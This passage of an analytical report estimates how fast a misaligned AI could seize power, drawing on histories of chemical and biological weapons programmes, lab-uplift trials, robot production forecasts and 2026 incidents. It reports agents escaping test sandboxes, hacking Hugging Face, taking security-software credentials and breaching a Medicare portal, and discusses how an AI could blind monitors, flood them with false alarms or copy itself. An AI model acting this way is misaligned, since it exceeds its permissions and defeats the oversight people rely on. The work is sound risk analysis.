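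Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), based partly on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, finds that biological weapons programmes were slow and expensive and rarely achieved as much as their budgets would suggest. The Soviet programme lasted about sixty years, cost an estimated $35 billion and involved thousands of people at hundreds of facilities. It produced working weapons, but its attempts to engineer new pathogens, the main aim of its last two decades, apparently never got past the exploratory stage. Iraq's programme had about a hundred staff and spent over $80 million in its last five years.

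| Programme | Time to a first usable weapon | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States, biological | About 10 years (1942 to early 1950s) | A small arsenal of bombs, after 27 years and about $700 million |
| Soviet Union, biological | Unclear | Several types of bomb, after about 60 years |
| Iraq, biological | About 5 years to filled bombs (1985 to 1990) | The bombs would have been ineffective |
| South Africa, biological | Never, in 12 years | Poisons for assassinations, for over $30 million |
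| United States, chemical | Just over a year (1917 to 1918) | Gas in quantity, mostly too late for the war |
| Soviet Union, nerve agents | About 14 years (1945 to 1959) | A large stockpile |
| Iraq, chemical | About 2 years (1981 to 1983) | Gas used against Iran and Iraqi Kurds |
| South Africa, chemical | Unclear | Mainly riot-control gas |

The total length of a programme is a poor measure of its lead time. The American biological programme ran for 27 years, until President Nixon ended it in 1969, but it had usable weapons well over a decade before then. Start dates are also debatable. Iraq first tried biological work in the 1970s, gave up and began again in 1985, so its programme took either five years or sixteen, depending on which start is counted.

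Chemical weapons usually took less time, but the Soviet Union needed about 14 years to mass-produce a nerve agent that Germany had already developed, even with captured German equipment and documents. Iraq was much faster because it was losing ground in a war and could buy much of what it needed from foreign companies. An AI working in secret might be in as much of a hurry, but it couldn't place orders as a government.

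### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, ran the best-documented weapons programme of any non-state group. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs that programme partly from interviews with key members, some of them on death row. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarizes their findings on the sect's biological weapons programme, which Japanese investigators had largely neglected because it hadn't hurt anyone.

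Aum began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. It had about 4,000 members by 1989 and 10,000 in Japan by 1995, along with some two dozen properties and offices in three other countries. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the apocalypse was coming. In 1990 the sect spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won almost no votes. After this attempt at persuasion failed, Asahara decided to bring about the apocalypse himself, and Aum turned to weapons.

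The man in charge of the biological work had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor, but neither had the practical experience it needed. In 1990 the sect sprayed huge quantities of a liquid it believed to be poisonous near American naval bases, an airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. The police didn't notice, and nobody fell ill, including a member who had nearly drowned in a tank of the liquid.

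That autumn the police arrested three of Aum's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the sect expected a raid and dismantled its laboratories. It didn't seriously resume biological work until 1992, more than a year later.

The second biological effort also failed completely. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of Aum's buildings, and the police collected samples but didn't test them until after the 1995 attack. According to Ouagrham-Gormley, the sect spent six years and about $10 million on biological weapons and failed at every stage. Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

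The chemical work went better. In 1993 a member with a master's degree in chemistry made the nerve agent sarin, and in June 1994 the sect released some in Matsumoto, where eight people eventually died. The attack came roughly a year after serious work on sarin began, but Aum had been building chemical facilities since 1990, so its whole chemical effort took closer to four years. It also built a factory to produce sarin on a large scale but never got it working properly.

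In March 1995 the sect again heard that the police were about to raid it, and this time the warning was correct. On 20 March members released sarin on the Tokyo underground to disrupt the investigation. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The police raided Aum's compounds two days later and arrested Asahara in May.

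At the launch of the study's first edition in 2011, Danzig explained why Aum's chemical and biological efforts differed. Trained chemists can follow a recipe, he said, but with biology "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). That seems plausible and fits Iraq's experience. But Aum's chemist had the right training and its head of biology didn't, so staffing could explain the difference as much as the science does. Bleek also thinks that the sect's bungling explains about as much of its failure as the difficulty of the task, and that later groups may be less inept.

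### Skill, organization and secrecy

Ouagrham-Gormley argues that having the right materials, equipment and scientific papers does not take a group most of the way to a biological weapon. Living organisms behave unpredictably, and scientists learn to handle them through practice, preferably alongside someone who already knows how. They often can't write down what they have learned. This "tacit knowledge" fades when people stop practising, and experience with one organism doesn't necessarily help with another.

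No single person knows everything a complex programme needs. Specialists have to tell each other about their problems and failures, so a badly managed programme can go wrong even if all its scientists are good. Secrecy makes this harder, because managers who fear leaks keep people from talking to each other. The article *Barriers to Bioweapons* argues that small programmes such as Aum's and South Africa's suffered from the same problems as large ones, and that hidden programmes suffered more.

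The Manhattan Project is a partial exception. It was extremely secret, yet it tested a nuclear weapon in July 1945, less than three years after its founding in August 1942. It had more than 100,000 workers and nearly unlimited priority, and Robert Oppenheimer insisted on open discussion among the scientists at Los Alamos. The open discussion supports her point about organization, but the workforce and priority suggest that some other programmes were slow because their governments didn't care enough.

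Her evidence comes mostly from programmes that ended by the 1990s, and machines now do much laboratory work that people used to do by hand. She doubts that automation removes the barrier, since the machines also need skilled operators who can tell when something has gone wrong. Her argument is strongest for people working without expert help, but a capable AI might provide that help.

### Better advice and unavoidable waiting

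An AI could probably shorten the delays that came from bad decisions and poor communication. Aum spent years without checking whether its approach could work, and a competent adviser might have pointed this out in the first week. Thousands of copies of an AI could share every result without telling another person, so secrecy would hinder learning less. Hands-on skill is harder to replace, because somebody still has to practise even if the AI can describe a movement or look at a photograph.

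Advice does least for construction, deliveries and experiments that take a fixed time. It also does nothing about a government that loses interest.

Good judgment can still reduce the number of experiments. Suppose a research project needs ten successful experiments that each take two weeks. A team that chooses the right next experiment 40 percent of the time will need about 25 attempts, or 50 weeks. At 80 percent, it will need about 25 weeks. An AI that made each choice half an hour faster would save only about 12 hours over the 50-week project.

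Current models seem weak at this kind of judgment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics and asked them what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 percent of the grading criteria, though Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus took 35. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had knowledge they had failed to use, so a modest improvement in training might raise the scores quickly. However, the test is small and treats whatever the laboratory decided as the right answer.

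*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

### A trial with 153 beginners

The best direct evidence on AI and hands-on skill is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

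Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference of one person is very weak evidence about whether AI helps. The researchers had expected 40 percent of people with AI to succeed and 19 percent of those without it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

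They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a secondary analysis, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and on one basic task they succeeded about six days sooner. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

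This result does not prove that laboratory skill protects the world from AI-assisted amateurs. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (November 2026) went through the participants' chats and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In one task, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but only 29 had settled on an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The success rate in the hands-on part for people with a workable approach could therefore have been as high as 41 percent, about twice the rate implied by the original count.

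People who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, so 41 percent is probably too high for everyone else. Still, the reanalysis suggests that some failures came from the models' mistakes rather than the beginners' lack of laboratory skill. Newer models no longer make several of those mistakes.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. This is a serious gap because the result that people quote is from 2025, and the models in it are more than a year old.

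### What the newest system cards report

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as capable of significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1. Anthropic doesn't think the model has reached CB-2, which concerns new chemical and biological weapons, because several weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce experts.

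thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes an account of an exercise in which expert teams had 16 hours to write research plans with help from the later Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the model sped up this kind of desk work about sevenfold. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept misjudging which ideas were new and which details mattered. Anthropic again concluded that the model hadn't reached CB-2. thezvi agrees, though he doubts that this method would catch a sudden improvement in advance.

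The exercise didn't include a laboratory. The results fit the history fairly well, in that AI greatly reduces the time spent on reading and planning while judgment improves more slowly. They don't justify the four months that U3 needs in Clymer's story, but they don't rule out that timescale for a far more capable AI.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the public version, Fable, has extra biology safeguards and that organizations must apply for access to Mythos. These measures make it harder for a person to misuse the model, but they would do less against a misaligned model already running inside its developer's systems with the safeguards off.

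The beginners' trial is also an imperfect guide to what the AI in the takeover scenarios could do, because that AI doesn't have to rely on undergraduates. If it could persuade or deceive trained scientists into helping, it would avoid most of the skill problem. Its timetable would then depend on how long recruitment takes, and a scientist can become suspicious in a way that a student using a chatbot can't.

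### From release to effect

A chemical attack harms people within minutes or hours, mostly near the place of release. Its targets know at once that something has happened, though not always who did it. After the Matsumoto attack, police suspected a local resident for months.

A contagious disease takes weeks or months to spread through a population. Even omicron, in Hendrycks and colleagues' example, took about 100 days. At first the disease may look like a natural outbreak. The attacker can't control its spread, and it may infect the attacker's helpers as readily as anyone else.

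Disease is an awkward tool for coercion. Carrying out the threat uses up the attacker's leverage, as it does with a threat to destroy a payment network, unless the attacker also has a cure that people believe works. A chemical threat is easier to repeat or withdraw, but each attack affects a small area, so governing a country this way would take a great many weapons and someone to deliver them.

### Why destruction is not rule

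In March 1988 Iraqi forces killed thousands of people with gas in the Kurdish town of Halabja. By the end of 1991, after an uprising and Western intervention, Iraq's government had lost control of most of the Kurdish north, including Halabja. Its hold on the region had depended on the soldiers and officials stationed there, and its record of mass killing didn't restore its control after they withdrew.

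An AI would have the same problem. Like U3, it would also need robots or surviving workers to keep its own machines running.

Robots are still far too scarce for that. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of them for research or marketing. It also considers what would happen if robots became good at manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027.

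| Type | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Yearly output by end of 2030: achievable | More ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million |

A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if everything goes well, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant can take six to ten months. Precision gears for the joints of humanoid robots are the tightest constraint, and the current supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. War can speed up production. American fighter output grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before mobilization for the Second World War and 2.8 a year afterwards. But building a synthetic rubber industry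 from almost nothing took four years, despite enormous government spending.

Drones could arrive much sooner than humanoids. Ukraine's drone production began in small workshops and grew to over 2 million a year during the war with Russia. Drones can't repair a power station, but an AI could use them to watch and threaten survivors, which might be enough to make them work.

Even 10 million humanoid robots a year is small compared with a world workforce of more than three billion. An AI that needed 100 million robots to keep a reduced economy going would take between three and four years to make them if output started at 10 million a year and doubled every year. The number required would depend on how many hours a day the robots worked and how often they broke down.

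Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build more robots. *The industrial explosion* argues that AI-directed human workers could increase physical output tenfold within a few years, and that fully automated factories could then copy themselves about once a year with current technology. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar doubling time by a different method, using American government tables of what each industry buys from the others. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both calculations describe an economy that does not exist, and both could be too optimistic about how quickly machines can take over repairs and mining.

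All of these estimates also assume that factories, ports and suppliers keep working. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would require roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with about 40,000 construction workers and up to 120,000 operators. A devastating attack would remove many of these workers and stop most deliveries, so an AI that attacked before building the robots would be left with roughly the ones it already had. It would do much better to build them first, with human help and probably in the open, so any attack it could hope to survive would come after several years of persuasion and construction.

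## How quickly governments and institutions react

Several years is enough time to pass a law, hold an election or disconnect a data centre, but a government would first have to notice that something was wrong, understand what it was and decide what to do. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly did things their developers had not intended, and the records of those incidents show roughly how long each stage took.

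### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the known timings come from the incident report OpenAI published in August.

*OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, reports that the first warning came in late May, more than six weeks before the attack, when an OpenAI team saw agents reach the open internet. On 5 July, staff opened a security incident after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal file store. By early the next morning, they had rebuilt the store and closed the weakness that had let agents become its administrators. Less than 47 hours later, agents had reached the internet again by another route. Staff had acted within hours, but they hadn't understood how persistent the agents were.

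Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they took less than 13 hours to get administrator access to several groups of machines. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

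On 19 July, OpenAI's security software raised an alarm about agents that were attacking the company's own systems in a separate test. While investigating, staff happened to find stolen Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, and by 20 July they suspected that OpenAI's own models were responsible. The times on 19 July (in UTC) show how much can happen between an alarm and a response.

| Time | Event |
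|---|---|
| 12:03 | Security software raises the alarm |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, some of them credentials for the security software |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of an underlying server |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | Agents solve the exercise they had been set |
| 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the test |
| 00:55, next day | Staff delete the administrator account |

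Five and a half hours is quick for a Sunday, but the agents finished their task three minutes before anyone began to stop them.

OpenAI believed by 23 July that it had stopped all work involving the family of models behind the Hugging Face attack, but on 29 July it found another version still running. Finding the last version took ten days from the alarm, even though OpenAI controlled the machines and had every reason to search them thoroughly. Finding copies on other people's servers would presumably take much longer.

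A fuller explanation came on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the 91-page analysis that METR and Redwood Research released the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their analysis doesn't cover the warnings in May or the response.

Hugging Face didn't need the explanation to defend itself. It had already replaced two of the stolen credentials by the time OpenAI got in touch. Defenders can sometimes lock out an intruder without knowing who it is, although OpenAI's failed repair in early July shows that this doesn't always work.

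### Two pauses

A company can stop its own work much faster than a government can order it to. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments. They found several previously unknown ways out, which OpenAI closed before it resumed training on 1 October.

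Those repairs took eleven days, which was hardly enough time for outsiders to check them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but by late October they had not verified this.

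### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and read some files that weren't public. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, on 10 September, and staff there first saw the email the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from 18 June, the date in America at the time of the break-in.

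Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the breach in its own records | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | At least 29 days more |
| Agency staff see the email | 35.5 hours |
| Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | Just over 4 days, including a weekend |

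The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency rated the incident's impact "low", and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

Services Australia was responsible for less than six of the 89 days between the break-in and the portal going offline. Even if its staff had read the email immediately and acted within the hour, the response would have been only about 6 percent shorter. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email. It is therefore unknown how long the government would have taken to notice the breach on its own, or whether it would have noticed at all.

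Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, and had since learned to share partial information sooner. His explanation is believable, because searching old records is slow. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. But because OpenAI waited, the only people who could close the hole did not know it existed.

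The Australian government then moved fairly quickly, accepting all 18 recommendations of a rapid review on 10 November, two months after the email. These included a new AI regulator and compulsory incident reports with a deadline. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* notes that the police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government planned to finish national standards by the end of the year and introduce legislation in 2027.

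### Disclosures and deadlines

The other delays of 2026 were similar or longer. In mid-September OpenAI published six reports of its models misbehaving. It had discovered the problems between 25 May and 9 August, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, so publication took five to sixteen weeks.

OpenAI's agents had also made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, beginning in mid-May. The edits were publicly visible, but the incident became widely known only in September, when outside researchers documented it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the case was similar to ones it had already shared. Anthropic also had delays, disclosing on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April.

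Governments are also slow to issue warnings. On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, an AI hacking tool that criminals had been using since at least August. In some of the attacks, intruders gained high-level access in less than three hours, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026).

Services Australia also has a poor record of reporting its own breaches, so a legal deadline is not enough without enforcement. Auditors found that the agency had reported 165 serious breaches to the privacy regulator since 2018, 117 of them at least 50 days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The law allows 30 days to assess a suspected breach. Only 27 percent of confirmed breaches met the required timeframe, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*.

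New rules for AI companies set much shorter limits.

| Rules | Type of incident | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
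| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |

All of these periods start when the company learns of the incident. If a 72-hour limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August at the latest instead of 10 September, but the limit would not have shortened the first 54 days. The breach might not have counted as a reportable incident anyway. California's definition, for example, concentrates on deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, whereas the Medicare agent had read some statistics and file names.

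### Pandemics, repairs and laws

COVID-19 is a better guide to how governments react to an obvious danger. Chinese authorities first reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019.

| Event | Days after the first report |
|---|---|
| Scientists publish the virus's genome | 11 |
| China locks down Wuhan | 23 |
| The World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency | 30 |
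| A volunteer receives the first trial dose of a vaccine | 76 |
| Britain locks down | 83 |
| Britain begins vaccinating the public | 343 |

Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genome. Testing, manufacturing and approval took nearly all of the remaining time, so designing the vaccine faster would have saved almost no time.

In the response to COVID-19, deciding was often the slowest political stage. WHO's advisers met on 22 and 23 January 2020, disagreed about whether the outbreak was an emergency, and met again a week later. If cases double every three days, they increase about fivefold in a week. Britain locked down two months after Wuhan, although its government had access to the same reports as everyone else.

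Countries that had made some decisions in advance reacted faster. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus, South Korea changed its laws so that regulators could approve tests quickly in an emergency. In January 2020 its officials asked companies to develop a test for Covid-19 and approved the first one eight days later.

Attackers have repeatedly exploited software flaws before the software's owners installed the fixes. In March 2017 the developers of the widely used program Apache Struts released a fix for a serious flaw. The American credit agency Equifax failed to install it, and intruders got in about two months later. Equifax noticed them after another 11 weeks, when staff renewed a certificate whose expiry had stopped a monitoring device from reading the network's traffic. It told the public in September, by which time the intruders had taken the personal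 details of more than 140 million people.

A fix can also exist for months before users get it. Developers fixed a flaw in Brotli, a common data compression tool, in February 2026, but they didn't know it was a security problem and released no new version. Users had to wait until OpenAI found the flaw and reported it in the autumn.

Owners of computer systems may now have far less time to install security patches. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the gap between someone detecting a weakness and attackers exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. He didn't say how this was measured, and the gap surely varies a great deal between weaknesses. But with a ten-hour gap, an organisation that checks its security inbox once a day would often be too late.

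Legislation is slower still. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024. The commission's power to fine the makers of general-purpose models began in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal, and some other rules start later. Legislators had to add most of the provisions on general-purpose models to the original proposal, because ChatGPT appeared 19 months after it was published.

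### Preparing for an AI emergency

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the American government could detect and respond to three kinds of AI emergency, including a loss of control. In the loss-of-control scenario, a company has a model that makes its research two to three times faster, close to METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models in October 2026. The company's next model appears to speed up research tenfold. Tests suggest that it will soon be able to deceive its overseers, and the safety staff doubt that they would notice if it did. Competitors are close behind, so the company uses the model anyway.

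A few employees in the scenario are alarmed, but they don't know which official to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Officials have heard of the danger but consider it less urgent than China or people misusing AI. The government could therefore lose weeks even though the necessary information is already inside the company.

Wasil and colleagues make ten recommendations, most of which would shorten one stage of the response. Regular interviews with employees, auditors stationed inside AI companies and a hotline run by specialists would help the government notice problems, and more training would help it understand them. Emergency plans with agreed triggers and a clearer division of responsibility between agencies would speed up decisions. Drills would show whether anyone could carry out the plans.

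The Medicare case suggests that an auditor inside the AI company would matter most. A specialist hotline would have saved a day and a half, plus perhaps a weekend. An auditor inside OpenAI might have saved weeks, since the company had known about the breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone. The auditor would probably have helped less during the 54 days before that, because OpenAI's own staff had access to the same records and hadn't yet found the breach.

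Triggers agreed in advance can save time even in a crisis nobody foresaw, provided somebody has the authority to act alone. On 11 September 2001, American air traffic managers ordered all civilian aircraft to land less than an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center. Around 4,500 planes were in the air. The official in charge, who was on his first day in the job, gave the order without waiting for the president or the transport secretary.

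An order to shut down AI might be much harder to give. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), the RAND researcher Michael Vermeer considered how governments could respond to an AI that had already spread around the world. He examined options such as shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, and releasing other AI systems to hunt the rogue one, but none looked reliable. The first two would also do enormous damage, so leaders would want to be very sure of the facts before choosing one, and an AI could gain time by keeping them unsure.

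### How much time each route leaves

Defenders can interrupt an open cyberattack only if an alarm goes off and somebody responds before the attack is over. OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours to respond on 19 July, which would be fast enough to interrupt a typical 15-hour run by GPT-6.2 Astra against AISI's hardened network. It would be too slow for an attack that the security consultant David Kennedy described on CNN. According to IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'*, AI agents stole data from one of his customers and encrypted its files in 14 minutes, and the company noticed about four and a half hours later. Nobody has independently verified his account.

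Only automatic defences can respond within 14 minutes. A computer can block a connection or stop an agent in less than a second. OpenAI had switched off such safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. False alarms make these defences harder to use everywhere. If a company's agents take 100 million actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000, it raises 1,000 false alarms a day. If each takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 21 full-time staff to check them. If every alarm stops the agent automatically, legitimate work stops 1,000 times a day. Managers will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, and a misaligned AI could encourage them by deliberately triggering alarms with harmless actions.

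Weapons are different because the victims notice them, though not always at once. A chemical attack is over before any government can respond, so what matters is how quickly the government can prevent the next one. Japanese police raided Aum Shinrikyo's compounds two days after the attack on the Tokyo underground, but nine months after the sect's attack in Matsumoto. Among contagious diseases, the omicron variant took 100 days to spread across much of the world. Governments managed to impose lockdowns within that amount of time, but not to provide vaccines. Lockdowns depend on people continuing to deliver food and run power stations.

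The claim that governments would have no time to respond is too strong as a general rule. Hugging Face shut out a group of capable agents within two days of noticing them, and OpenAI stopped another group in an afternoon. But those agents were trying to do well in a test and weren't trying very hard to survive. By 14:43 on 19 July, almost three hours before staff began to stop them, they had credentials for the security software that had raised the alarm. An AI that wanted to stay in control might have used those hours to stop the software from detecting it or to copy itself elsewhere. These cases show that people can contain AI agents that don't fight back, in companies where staff can still work and phone each other.

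Governments have the most time to react when an AI seizes power by persuasion, but they also have the least reason to act. In a small example, agents' edits to the German wiki were public for months without raising an alarm, because editing is normal on a wiki. An AI adviser that gave a minister good advice every day would seem just as normal. Officials rank incidents by the harm done, and Services Australia gave even an actual break-in its lowest level of concern, so it is hard to see what they would record about an adviser that had broken no rules and harmed nobody.

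Institutions may not act even on a clear warning. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4 despite the signs of sabotage, and detecting them faster wouldn't have changed the vote.

If a handover of power took twenty years, governments would have time to pass almost four laws in succession, each taking as long as the AI Act. Australia's response suggests that politicians can act faster after an incident, but a gradual loss of control might never include one. Officials would also probably be using AI to write the fourth law by the time they reached it.
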